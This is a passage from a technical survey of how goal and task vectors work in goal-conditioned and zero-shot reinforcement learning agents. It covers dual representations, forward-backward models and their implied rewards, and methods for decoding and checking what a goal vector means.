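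−log [ exp(cos(*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant, and a matching term runs from captions to images. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others, so the vector has to keep whatever distinguishes the captions. Few captions give a cup's position to the centimeter, so the encoder may ignore it. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several ways to give a robot its target, including a 512-number CLIP vector computed from a description of the object and the object's 3D position. The description identifies which object to look for, and the position gives its location.

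| Encoder family | What lowers the loss | What the vector tends to keep | What it may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variational autoencoder) | Rebuilding the image accurately | Whatever changes many pixels, including lighting | Small objects |
| Frozen image features (DINO type) | Matching outputs for altered crops of a picture | What the picture shows and, in later versions, its layout | Color casts, blur, exact framing |
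| Prediction in embedding space | Predicting the vector of a hidden or later part | Steady, predictable features | Unpredictable detail |
| Temporal distance | Estimating the steps between states | What takes long to change | What is quick to change |
| Contrastive image-language (CLIP) | Matching images with their captions | What captions mention | Exact positions and other things captions omit |

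### A goal as a set of travel times

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal entirely by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. Let V\*(*s*, *g*) be the value of the best policy that starts at *s* and receives a reward of 1 on reaching *g*, multiplied by a discount γ (slightly less than 1) for each step taken. They define the temporal distance as d\*(*s*, *g*) = log_γ V\*(*s*, *g*), which is the length of the shortest path when actions have no random effects. The dual representation of *g* is the function

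D_g(*s*) = d\*(*s*, *g*) for every state *s*

Suppose a block can be at position 0, 1, 2 or 3 and moves one position per step. The goal "block at 0" becomes the vector (0, 1, 2, 3), and "block at 2" becomes (2, 1, 0, 1). A person can read these vectors because each number is how many steps it takes to reach the goal from a known state, and a zero marks a state that meets the goal.

Park and colleagues prove that this representation is sufficient, meaning that an agent can act optimally with D_g as its only information about the goal. At state *s*, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of γ^D_g(*s′*), where *s′* is the next state. Since γ^D_g(*s′*) equals V\*(*s′*, *g*), an optimal agent would choose the same action.

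One experiment tested the exact version on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbors. It represented each board by its distances from 64 random boards. Agents trained on these distances learned faster and solved more puzzles than agents trained on the boards themselves. In this puzzle, the distances contain the same information as the board, so the gain came from how they organize it.

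A robot has far too many states to list, so Park and colleagues approximate the function with an inner product:

ψ(*s*) · φ(*g*) ≈ −(1 − γ^d\*(*s*, *g*)) / (1 − γ)

One network computes ψ(*s*) from the state and another computes φ(*g*) from the goal. Both networks learn from recorded behavior, and a separate policy then takes φ(*g*), usually 256 numbers, as its goal vector. With enough numbers in each vector, the inner product of ψ(*s*) and φ(*g*) can approximate any continuous function of *s* and *g* on a bounded region.

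The individual numbers in φ(*g*) no longer have meaning on their own. A person can still choose a known state, compute its inner product with the vector and convert the result to a travel time. That time is only as accurate as the networks' estimate for the state, and the method distinguishes poorly between distant states. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about −63 for a state 100 steps away, −99 for one 500 steps away, and −100 for one that can never reach the goal.

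### Results on 20 tasks

The main test used OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which agents learn from fixed recordings to move through mazes, dribble a ball, move cubes and solve button puzzles. The agents receive numerical states in thirteen tasks and only camera images in seven. Park and colleagues compared their vectors with the raw goal and four earlier learned representations. VIB compresses the goal, VIP learns straight-line distances that reflect travel time, TRA contrasts states that follow one another in a recording with states that don't, and BYOL-γ predicts future embeddings.

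| Training algorithm for the policy | Raw goal | VIB | VIP | TRA | BYOL-γ | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 34 | 35 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 41 |
| CRL | 33 | 3 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| GCFBC | 20 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 23 |

These are average success rates, in percent, on the 13 tasks with numerical states. Dual representations had the best average with the first two algorithms and tied with TRA on the third. The gains were large on cube tasks. For example, success with two cubes under GCIVL rose from 35% to 60%.

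The results for dual representations are more mixed than the abstract's claim that they "consistently improve" performance. With GCIVL, they scored higher than raw goals on 11 of the 20 tasks, the same on four and lower on five, though some of these differences are within the noise between training runs. On ball dribbling, dual representations scored 31% and raw goals scored 47%. On the two puzzles with camera images, dual representations scored 0%, while raw goal images scored 22% and 65%. Because of these two failures, raw images have the higher average over the seven image tasks, at about 38% compared with 30%.

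Park and colleagues attribute the puzzle failures to the use of a separate goal vector. A policy that takes the raw goal image can process it together with the current image from the first layer, whereas a goal vector has to be computed before it is combined with the current image. When they forced the raw-image policy to combine the images late, it also scored 0% on both puzzles. On these tasks, encoding the goal as a separate vector greatly reduces performance.

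### When somebody cares about the noise

The other theorem concerns noise, the part of an observation that doesn't matter for reaching the goal. Park and colleagues assume that each observation comes from exactly one underlying state. For a robot with a camera, their example of the underlying state is the poses of the arm and the objects, and the image is a noisy rendering of it. If ℓ(*g*) is the underlying state behind observation *g*, the theorem is:

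if ℓ(*g*₁) = ℓ(*g*₂), then D_g₁(*s*) = D_g₂(*s*) for every *s*

The reward for goal *g* is 1 when ℓ(*s*) = ℓ(*g*) and 0 otherwise, so replacing *g*₁ with *g*₂ changes no reward. The optimal values and travel times therefore stay the same.

The reward already treats the two observations as the same goal, so the theorem doesn't show that the difference between them is unimportant to people. Whoever chooses what belongs in the underlying state has to decide whether it is.

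Suppose the block example also includes a lamp that the robot can switch on or off in one step. If the underlying state contains only the block, "block at 0, lamp off" and "block at 0, lamp on" have identical travel times, which suits a person who doesn't care about the lamp. If the state also contains the lamp, the two goals differ, and a person with a child asleep in the room can ask for the lamp to be off. But then any photograph of the scene used as a goal also specifies the lamp, so the goal is over-specified for the person who doesn't care about it.

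Suppose the household robot's underlying state consists only of the poses of its arm and the cutlery. A photograph of clean forks in the drawer then has the same dual representation as one of dirty forks in the same places, so the owner can't use any photograph to ask for clean forks. Because the optimal policy takes the fastest route to the goal, the robot puts the forks straight from the dinner table into the drawer without washing them. The owner's records would still look fine, since the photograph shows clean forks, encoding it again gives the approved vector, and the robot has reached its goal exactly.

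The theorem also doesn't cover hidden objects. It assumes that each observation comes from only one underlying state, but a picture of a closed drawer could come from a state with the knife inside or one without it.

The learned vector φ(*g*) is harder to predict than the exact representation. In practice, Park and colleagues train it with a reward that counts only identical observations as the same goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. When they added random noise to the test goals in three environments, it held up better than raw goals. But that test covers small random disturbances, and dirt on a fork is a different kind of change. If every fork in the recordings is clean, the loss never depends on cleanliness, so nothing in training pushes the network to represent it. They also note that, in a maze task with a four-legged robot, the robot's horizontal position is enough to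 learn a good goal representation. If someone wants the robot to stand at a certain spot facing the door, the vector might therefore leave out the direction.

The owner can test the robot's encoder with two photographs of the drawer that differ only in whether the forks are clean. If the encoder gives both the same vector, the owner needs another way to specify clean forks, such as requiring the robot to take them only from a finished dishwasher. If the vectors differ, the owner still has to check whether the difference is large enough to change what the robot does.

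## Computing the reward a task vector stands for

Most of the goal vectors described so far stand for one target state. Some agents instead take a task vector, which stands for a reward function. A task vector can express "walk at one metre per second with both arms raised", which no single state captures. It also makes the goal easier to inspect, because a short formula that uses only the model's own features converts the vector back into a reward function, called the implied reward.

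These agents come from zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first learns about its world without any particular task and then has to pursue whatever reward a person supplies, with no further training. Researchers call the larger agents behavioral foundation models.

### Successor features

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it will collect, each multiplied by the discount γ once for every step of delay. Suppose a network φ describes each state by *d* numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(*s*) = φ(*s*) · *w*. The return is then the dot product of *w* and the policy's successor features, which are the discounted sum of the features of the states it will visit.

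For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and a policy visits a state with features (1, 0) and then one with features (1, 1). Its successor features are (1, 0) + 0.5 · (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). Under the weights *w* = (2, −1), the return is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and summing the discounted rewards, 2 + 0.5 · 1, gives the same number. The successor features don't depend on the weights, so an agent that has learned them can evaluate the same policy on a new task by changing *w*.

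A later version trains one network, ψ(*s*, *a*, *w*), to predict the successor features of the best policy for each *w*. The agent takes the action with the highest ψ · *w*. When a person supplies a new reward, a program fits *w* to a sample of scored states by least squares. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the features usually need a separate training objective, which determines which rewards a weighted sum of the features can express.

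### Forward-backward models

A forward-backward model learns its features and its predictions together. It starts from the successor measure M(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺), the discounted number of times the policy will visit state *s*⁺ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The return for any reward is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. A full table of visits would be far too large, so the model approximates it with two networks:

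M(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) ≈ F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · B(*s*⁺) × ρ(*s*⁺)

The forward network F summarizes where the agent is heading, the backward network B summarizes a state as somewhere to end up, and ρ is how common the state is in the training data. Multiplying by the reward and summing over states gives a return of F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*, where

*z* = E[r(*s*) B(*s*)]

This is the task vector. It is the average of the B vectors in the training data, each multiplied by its state's reward. The agent takes the action with the highest F · *z*. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, also set out the formula for the other direction:

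R_z(*s*) = B(*s*)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ *z*

E[BBᵀ] is a *d*-by-*d* matrix that records how large the features are and how much they overlap. If we encode R_z with the first formula, the matrix and its inverse cancel and leave *z*, so R_z is one of the rewards that could have produced *z*. It is also the least-squares fit to every other such reward. Designers often add a training penalty that pushes the matrix toward the identity, and then R_z(*s*) is roughly B(*s*) · *z*.

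When the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the formula recovers it exactly, and a perfectly trained agent behaves optimally for that reward.

### A world with three states

Suppose a world has three equally common states, *a*, *b* and *c*, and B gives each of them two features.

| State | Features B | First person's reward | Second person's reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
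| *a* | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| *b* | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| *c* | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1/3 |
| a new state | (3, 0) | none given | none given | 2 |

The first person wants the agent at *a* and nowhere else. Only *a* contributes to the average, so *z* = 1/3 · (1, 0) = (1/3, 0). To compute the reward *z* stands for, we need the matrix E[BBᵀ], which has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by *z* gives the weights (2/3, −1/3), and the dot product of each state's features with these weights gives the last column.

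The implied reward at *a* is a third lower than the person specified, and the implied rewards at *b* and *c* are negative and positive instead of zero. The features of *c* are the sum of those of *a* and *b*, so the implied reward at *c* always equals the sum of the implied rewards at *a* and *b*. The specified reward, 1 at *a* only, does not satisfy this constraint, so the formula returns the nearest reward that does.

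The second person's reward gives 1/3 · [2 · (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1)], which is also (1/3, 0). This person most wants the agent to avoid *c*, yet the implied reward ranks *c* second, ahead of *b*, so the agent will head for *c* if something blocks the way to *a*. Nobody can tell from the vector which person wrote the reward, because adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a reward leaves *z* unchanged.

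Because a task vector is short, many rewards share the same one. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) justifies pursuing the implied reward rather than one of the others. If we know nothing about the task and treat the score at every state as independent random noise, the implied reward is the average of all the rewards that share the vector, and the best policy for the vector is the optimal policy for that average.

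The justification depends on the noise assumption, and Ollivier notes that it fails in general for rewards that pick out one goal state. In the example, "1 at *b*" and "1 at *c*" encode to (0, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). If we knew that people always ask for a single state, (1/3, 0) could only mean *a*. So the best guess about what a person meant can differ from the implied reward, which training is meant to make the agent maximize.

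Adding 1 to the reward of every state doesn't change the best behavior in a task that never ends, but it can change the reward the vector stands for. If the first person writes (2, 1, 1) instead of (1, 0, 0), the implied reward becomes 4/3 at *a*, 1/3 at *b* and 5/3 at *c*, and the agent prefers *c*. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that in an exact forward-backward model, F stays the same when a constant is added to the reward or the reward is multiplied by a positive number. The paper uses this property to test whether a trained model has reached the exact solution.

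The implied reward also depends on the data used for the averages. A reward of 1 at *a*, 0 at *b* and 1 at *c* obeys the rule, so on the training data it encodes to (2/3, 1/3) and is recovered exactly. If the person instead computes the vector from a fresh sample in which half the states are *c* and a quarter each are *a* and *b*, the result is (3/4, 1/2). The agent learned from the training data, so the matrix from that data still applies, and it gives implied rewards of 1, 1/4 and 5/4. State *c* now has a higher reward than *a*, although the person scored them equally. Ollivier's remedy is to multiply by the inverse matrix when encoding, with the matrix computed from the same sample as the vector, as successor features do. For a reward in the span, this gives the same weights whatever the sample. For a reward outside the span, the sample still affects the fit.

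Finally, a state with features (3, 0) has an implied reward of 2, three times that of *a*, though no training state has such features. The formula is linear in the features, so it extrapolates beyond the training data, and the agent will prefer the new state to every training state. We can at least detect this case by computing B(*s*)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ B(*s*), whose average over the training data always equals the number of features. It is 2 for each of *a*, *b* and *c*, and 18 for the new state. A high value shows that the features are unusual, but an unfamiliar state with features (1, 0) would pass this check and receive the same implied reward as *a*.

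### Adding task vectors

Both formulas are linear, so adding two task vectors adds their implied rewards at every state. This makes edits to a task vector more predictable than edits to an image embedding. A person who wants to add a preference can encode it as a separate vector, add the two vectors, and calculate the new reward of any state before the agent moves.

The result can still be surprising, because adding task vectors adds their implied rewards, not the behaviors they produce. The vector for "1 at *b*" has implied rewards of −1/3 at *a*, 2/3 at *b* and 1/3 at *c*. Adding it to the vector for "1 at *a*" gives (1/3, 1/3), with implied rewards of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. One can predict from these rewards that the agent will prefer *c*, which was in neither request, rather than divide its time between *a* and *b*.

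An edit also changes the implied reward at states the person did not have in mind. Any change to the two numbers that raises the implied reward at *a* must change it at *b*, *c*, or both.

Many models store task vectors at a fixed length, by convention the square root of the number of features, as *CrossBFM* (2026) notes. Fixing the length of one vector is harmless, because multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies the implied reward and doesn't change which behavior is best. But fixing the lengths before adding two vectors discards their relative weights. If a person cares ten times as much about *a* as about *b*, the person has to put those weights back by hand.

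In some models the length of the task vector has a meaning. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, train policies that are rewarded for acting randomly as well as for the task. A zero vector produces a uniformly random policy, and longer vectors produce more predictable ones. They built this model for objectives that aren't sums of rewards, such as using two actions equally often in a problem with only one state. An ordinary forward-backward model may contain no policy that does this, because its policies choose the action with the highest score.

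### Rewards outside the span

The three-state world would need three features to express every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach let rewards also depend on the action, and prove that an exact forward-backward model needs at least as many features as state-action pairs. For a robot with continuous positions, no finite number is enough. With too few features, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted returns. Those rewards may not include the ones people care about.

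Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors exactly in a small simulated building with 104 positions and four actions. Successor features have an explicit reward error, the gap between a reward and its best weighted sum. Forward-backward models have no such term in their error bound, but using a short vector causes errors in their successor measure. The methods had comparable total error from different sources.

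Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied how the gap affects behavior. They prove that an agent optimal for the reconstructed reward loses at most

‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞

compared with an agent optimal for the true one. The first factor measures how differently the two agents distribute their visits over states, and the second is the largest reward error at any state. In the three-state world the largest error is 1/3 for the first person and 4/3 for the second, from the same vector.

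Least squares is a poor way to choose a vector when high-reward states are rare. If one state in a thousand has reward 1 and the others have 0, a reconstruction that gives every state 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001. Tu and colleagues therefore start from the least-squares vector and adjust it in small steps that raise the implied reward at states with high true reward and lower it at the others. They use a penalty to keep the result near the starting vector, and they leave the model unchanged.

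This is why a vector that fits the reward less closely can work better. For the rewritten reward (2, 1, 1), least squares ranked *c* first. The vector (1/3, −1/3) implies rewards of 1, −1 and 0, so it ranks *a* first, even though its mean squared error is 2, compared with 4/9 for least squares.

With forward-backward features, the adjustment raised average success from 40.8% to 44.8% on nine OGBench tasks with numerical states. It also improved results on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. Some other features gave larger gains; with TD-JEPA, for example, success rose from 32.6% to 45.3%.

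More features did not solve the problem. Tu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a maze with feature vectors of different lengths and kept the number of scored states fixed:

| Number of features | Success, least squares | Success, adjusted vector |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

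With 500 features, the model already contained a policy that succeeded about 80% of the time, but least squares failed to find the vector for it. So when such an agent fails, the cause may be the way the vector is computed from the reward, in which case retraining the model would be the wrong fix.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to that step. The usual vector can lead the agent into states that the training data barely cover, where its estimates are unreliable. The method chooses a better vector by estimating how far each candidate would shift the agent's visits away from the data. The paper reports gains on every benchmark tried. When Tu and colleagues ran the method on the nine OGBench tasks, it averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares. It raised one task from 7.6% to 33.5% and lowered another from 52.4% to 41.5%.

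### Vectors the agent has not practiced

The read-back formula assigns an implied reward to every vector, including vectors not used in training. Whether the agent pursues that reward depends on F, which is trained on a sample of task vectors. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes a common recipe that draws half of this sample at random from all directions and the other half from the B vectors of recorded states.

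Bendib and colleagues argue that random task vectors are mostly uninformative. An agent's possible behaviors differ along only a few directions in the feature space, and a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to those. They prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over random task vectors, equals the total variance of the behaviors divided by *d*, the number of feature dimensions. If behaviors vary in two directions out of 256, with variance 1 in each, the average is 2/256, or about 0.008. Almost every policy then earns nearly the same return, and training noise hides the differences.

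Their alternative takes a stretch of recorded movement, adds up its discounted features and uses the result, scaled to length 1, as a training task. This improved performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. But the agent then trains mostly on tasks that resemble recorded behavior, so an edited vector that points elsewhere may imply a clear reward even though the agent has no competent policy for it.

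Trained forward networks are also inaccurate for actions missing from the data. A successor measure counts visits, so it can't be negative. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, computed it from trained models on two simulated walking tasks and found many negative values and some enormous ones. Making the networks bigger didn't help, but keeping the policy close to the recorded actions and changing the network design did. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that a forward-backward model predicted higher returns as its dataset became smaller and poorer, while its actual returns were low.

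In these cases the agent can do something else even when the implied reward is calculated correctly. Ollivier observes that a forward-backward policy matches its implied reward only if F is perfectly trained, and suggests training the policy directly on the implied reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach instead train F to predict the visits of one fixed policy, the one that produced the data, and then improve on that policy once for each task. In small test problems their method came about 100,000 times closer to its exact solution than the standard method did, and in ten larger domains its average performance was 24% better.

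Errors in B can make the model misidentify the task, as happened when Jeen added random noise to the observations that B receives. The agent may then competently pursue an unintended reward.

### Humanoid robots

BFM-Zero is a forward-backward model that controls the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. While it runs, its policy receives a task vector of 256 numbers with norm 16, measurements of the robot's own body and a record of its recent actions, and it outputs targets for 29 joints. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Jacobian Steer* that its training included no object handling or interaction with the surroundings. The model therefore had no examples that could tie a task vector to an open door or a lifted cube.

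They nevertheless found vectors that make the robot lift a shutter and walk under it. Their method proposes changes to the joint targets, calculates which small change in the vector would produce them, rescales the new vector to length 16, and tries it in simulation. A search that changed the vector directly never found one that lifts the shutter. Since the model's training included no shutters, the implied rewards of the successful vectors show at best which movements the vectors favor, and a reader would have to work out the effect on the shutter separately.

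Other models handle the surroundings in different ways. *P-BFM* (2026) defines rewards on the robot's body, and a policy that senses the terrain adapts the movement to the ground. In *I-BFM* (2026), the reward can include the motion of a box and the robot's contact with it. A task such as carrying the box has several phases, each with its own reward and vector, and a program switches between phases according to distance, contact and progress. Anyone inspecting that robot needs to know the reward each vector implies and the switching rule.

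All these systems use the formula only to turn a reward into a vector. No study seems to have computed the rewards implied by a trained humanoid's vectors and compared them with what the robot does. The closest work is by Tu and colleagues, who compare reconstructed rewards with true rewards to choose better vectors and judge the result by the return on the true reward.

The missing study could use existing methods. With the B network and a sample of its training states, researchers could calculate the matrix, score every state in the sample and look at the states with the highest and lowest scores. They could then choose one vector, *z*, run the robot with *z* and with many other vectors, and add up the reward implied by *z* along each run. If the robot collects more of that reward with another vector than with *z*, the policy for *z* is not maximizing the reward that the formula assigns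 to *z*.

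## Translating a goal vector back into images, words or physical quantities

A formula converts a task vector back into a reward, but a goal vector that stands for a target state usually has no such formula. Interpreting one requires comparing it with the vectors of known states or training a second model to translate it. Both methods return an answer for any vector, even a random one, so the reader also has to work out which parts of the answer come from the vector and which come from the method.

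### The nearest recorded states

The simplest method, which needs no extra training, is to encode every recorded state and show the ten or twenty closest to the goal vector. These are real scenes, so they contain no invented details. If the agent's scoring rule uses the same distance, every result within the tolerance belongs to the satisfaction set.

The neighbours may share features that are not part of the goal, so a fair reading compares them with a random sample of recordings. If a towel lies on the counter in nine of the ten neighbours, but also in 90% of all recordings, the towel is no evidence about the vector. If the lamp is off in all ten neighbours but in only half of all recordings, the vector probably depends on the lamp or on something correlated with it, because ten random recordings would all show the lamp off only about once in 1,000 tries.

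The nearest recording can also be far from the goal vector. In the scene with the block and the lamp, suppose the recordings cover block positions from −5 to 5 and the goal vector is (3, 0). The nearest recording shows a block at 5, and its vector (0.5, 0) is 2.5 away from the goal, well outside the tolerance of 0.2. A viewer can't tell this from the picture, so the program should print the distance beside it.

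### Decoding the goals of a hierarchical agent

In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chooses goals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. A network generates these goals directly instead of encoding them from an image or sentence, so a person can only find out what they mean by translating them.

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, built an agent of this type called Director. Its world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next, compresses the camera images and past actions into a state vector of 1,024 numbers. The world model also has a decoder, which learns to rebuild the camera image from the state vector. Every eight steps, a network called the manager picks one of eight options in each of eight slots, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. Another network turns the combination into a goal vector of 1,024 numbers.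 The worker, the low-level policy, then earns a reward for making the state vector *s* resemble the goal vector *g*:

reward = (*g* · *s*) / *m*², where *m* is the larger of the two lengths

The reward reaches 1 only when the two vectors have the same direction and length. A state vector with the goal vector's direction but half its length scores 0.5.

Goal vectors and state vectors share a space, so the world model's decoder can turn a goal into a picture without further training. In a maze, the decoded goals for a simulated four-legged robot showed first a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind that object. In Crafter, a game in which the agent gathers materials, the decoded goals showed higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory display. As night fell, they showed a small cave or island where the agent could hide from monsters.

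These pictures still needed interpretation. In another maze, the decoded goal showed the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and teleports away, which makes sense only to someone who knows the game. In Crafter, each picture included the terrain as well as the inventory. Hafner and colleagues concluded that the goals mostly concerned the inventory, but the pictures don't mark which parts count, and the worker's reward is computed from all 1,024 numbers.

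A picture can also omit part of the goal. Decoded goals for a simulated walking figure showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The state vectors can contain velocities, which a still image can't show, and Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goals probably included high forward speed. They suggest that decoded goals could help people investigate failures afterwards and, in some situations, intervene while the agent runs, but someone relying on the images alone would miss any speed requirement.

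In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues made a decoder part of the agent. Their high-level policy outputs a point *z* in the learned space, and a separately trained reconstruction network ψ turns it into a complete state, which the low-level policy pursues for 50 steps. They trained ψ to minimize the average of ‖ψ(φ(*s*)) − *s*‖, where φ is the encoder. Printing ψ(*z*) therefore shows the exact goal the low-level policy receives, in coordinates and joint angles. In Director, the worker receives the vector itself, and the decoded picture is only for people.

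The decoded state contains details that the high-level policy may not have chosen. The state of the simulated four-legged robot has 15 numbers, covering its position, orientation and joint angles, and the encoder largely suppresses the joint angles. The network ψ still has to output a value for every joint, so it fills in values that were typical in training, and the low-level policy pursues those too.

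Many later agents have no decoder because their encoders learn by predicting vectors rather than reconstructing images. Getting images from such an agent requires training a decoder afterwards, much as Ghosh and colleagues trained ψ. For language models, researchers have used translators that turn vectors into sentences.

### What the decoder adds

If a decoder learns by minimizing squared error, the best it can do is return the average of the training states that have the given vector:

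decoder(*z*) = E[ *s* | encoder(*s*) = *z* ]

A decoder's output depends on its training data as well as the goal vector. Suppose an encoder records a block's position but not its colour, and 95% of the training blocks were red. A decoder that averages over the possible colours then draws a reddish block for every goal. A person would read the goal as "red block at 2", although a blue block at 2 meets it equally well. An image generator that draws one plausible picture would be even more misleading, because it would show a crisp red block about 95% of the time.

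A decoder that outputs the average of the states sharing a goal vector can produce a state that doesn't meet the goal. If an encoder records how far a block is from the centre but not on which side, blocks at −2 and 2 have the same vector. When both positions are equally common, the decoder puts the block at 0, although the goal is for it to be two units from the centre.

The formula doesn't cover a vector that no training state produced. The network's output for such a vector often still resembles the training images, because the network was trained only on those. Such vectors can arise in ordinary use, since Director's manager can choose code combinations that no recorded state has produced.

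### Checking a decoded goal

One check is to encode the decoded state again and measure the distance between the new vector and the goal vector. This catches the block drawn at 0, because its vector differs from the goal's. If the distance is within the tolerance, the decoded state is in the satisfaction set.

However, re-encoding doesn't expose the problem with the red block, because the encoder ignores colour, so a red block and a blue one both match the goal vector exactly. A person can test a suspicious detail by changing it and encoding the picture again to see whether the vector changes. Director needs a longer check because its state vectors depend on past images and actions as well as the current image.

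A second decoder can expose details that the first one filled in. If one decoder draws a red block and the other a blue one, the vector probably doesn't determine the colour. If both draw red, that is weak evidence that the vector does determine it when the decoders have similar training data, because two decoders trained on the same recordings of mostly red blocks will both draw red anyway. The second decoder should therefore be trained on data with a different mix of colours.

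Control vectors are vectors whose correct translation a person already knows, or that have no meaning to translate:

| Control vector | What its translation helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The encoding of a known scene, with the scene hidden from the reader | How often the reader's description is right |
| The average of all training vectors | Which details the decoder draws by default |
| A random vector of the same length as the goal vector | Whether a clear, sensible picture is evidence of anything |

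Readers can also use the known scenes to measure a separate error rate for each type of detail. Suppose they describe 100 decoded scenes and get the block's position wrong in 3 and its colour wrong in 48. They can then trust decoded positions for similar scenes but should ignore decoded colours. These rates may not hold for goals that a manager generates, because such goals may be unlike any encoded scene.

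### Probes, plots and dictionaries

A probe returns a single quantity, such as "block at 1.9". Researchers train it on recorded states in which the quantity is known, then apply it to the goal vector. It can recover quantities that a picture doesn't show, such as velocities in Director, if the recordings include them. But a probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the quantity. If the lamp was on whenever the block was on the left, a probe for the block's position may respond to the lamp instead. Even a quantity that the probe reads perfectly may have almost no effect on the agent's score, as in the block and lamp example.

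A probe also recovers only the information it was trained to predict. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid toward a goal square. The goal was part of a written prompt, so they trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. One version of the grid also contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A probe for the goal square would not reveal this pull toward the key.

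Plots show many vectors at once. Ghosh and colleagues reduced their vectors to two dimensions while preserving distances as well as possible. They varied one part of the state at a time, and the points spread widely when the robot's position changed but stayed close together when its joints moved. *PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) plots a robot model's vectors in three dimensions as it puts two moka pots on a stove. The model's original vectors overlapped across the stages of the task, while those from the paper's added network were more clearly separated by stage.

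Such a plot leaves out most of the space. Principal component analysis, the method in *PF-RL*, keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the block and lamp scene, where the lamp accounts for most of the distance between vectors, a plot along the first principal direction would show only the lamp. Groups that overlap in a plot may therefore be far apart in the full space.

Clustering assigns a goal to a group of recorded states. Ghosh and colleagues clustered their vectors, and in a building with four rooms the clusters matched the rooms, so a goal could be read as "somewhere in this room". They chose the number of clusters by hand, and the clustering algorithm returns that many groups even for data with no natural groups.

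A sparse dictionary splits one vector into parts that people can label. Training finds a large set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them:

*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with most of the weights *a* equal to zero

A person looks at the recordings in which a direction has its largest weights and labels the direction, for example "drawer open". The translation of a goal vector is then a short list of these labels with their weights. A label can be wrong for the same reason a reading from nearest neighbours can, because the recordings may share several features and the person may name the wrong one.

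The sum is also only an approximation of the goal vector. If a vector has length 16 and the dictionary accounts for 95% of its squared length, the remainder has length 3.6, which may be many times the tolerance. To check whether the remainder matters, a person can give the agent the reconstructed vector and see whether its behavior changes. Even for language models, where Anthropic has worked with such tools for several years, its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tools' outputs as complex objects that still need interpretation.

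### Explanations in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another language model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training combined question-and-answer conversations, classification tasks and prediction of the surrounding text. In one demonstration, a model had learned to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle's answers identified both the goal of the game and the secret word. Oracles with narrow training generalized well, and more varied training data improved them further.

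An oracle's answer about a goal vector may be correct but have little to do with how the model uses the vector. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a "text-inversion confound", in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text alone. Suppose a robot is told to "put the apple in the drawer", but its policy treats any container as a drawer. An oracle that recovers the sentence will give the goal as "the drawer" and miss that the policy would accept any container.

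*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested a similar worry by giving the explaining model the original input text without the activations. On some existing test tasks, the activations added nothing that the explaining model couldn't get from the text. High accuracy on such a task therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the inside of the other model, and the explanation may be plausible but false. For a goal vector encoded from a sentence, the equivalent control is to ask the same questions with only the sentence. A goal vector without a source avoids this confound, but it has no original sentence to compare the answer with, which would be the easiest check.

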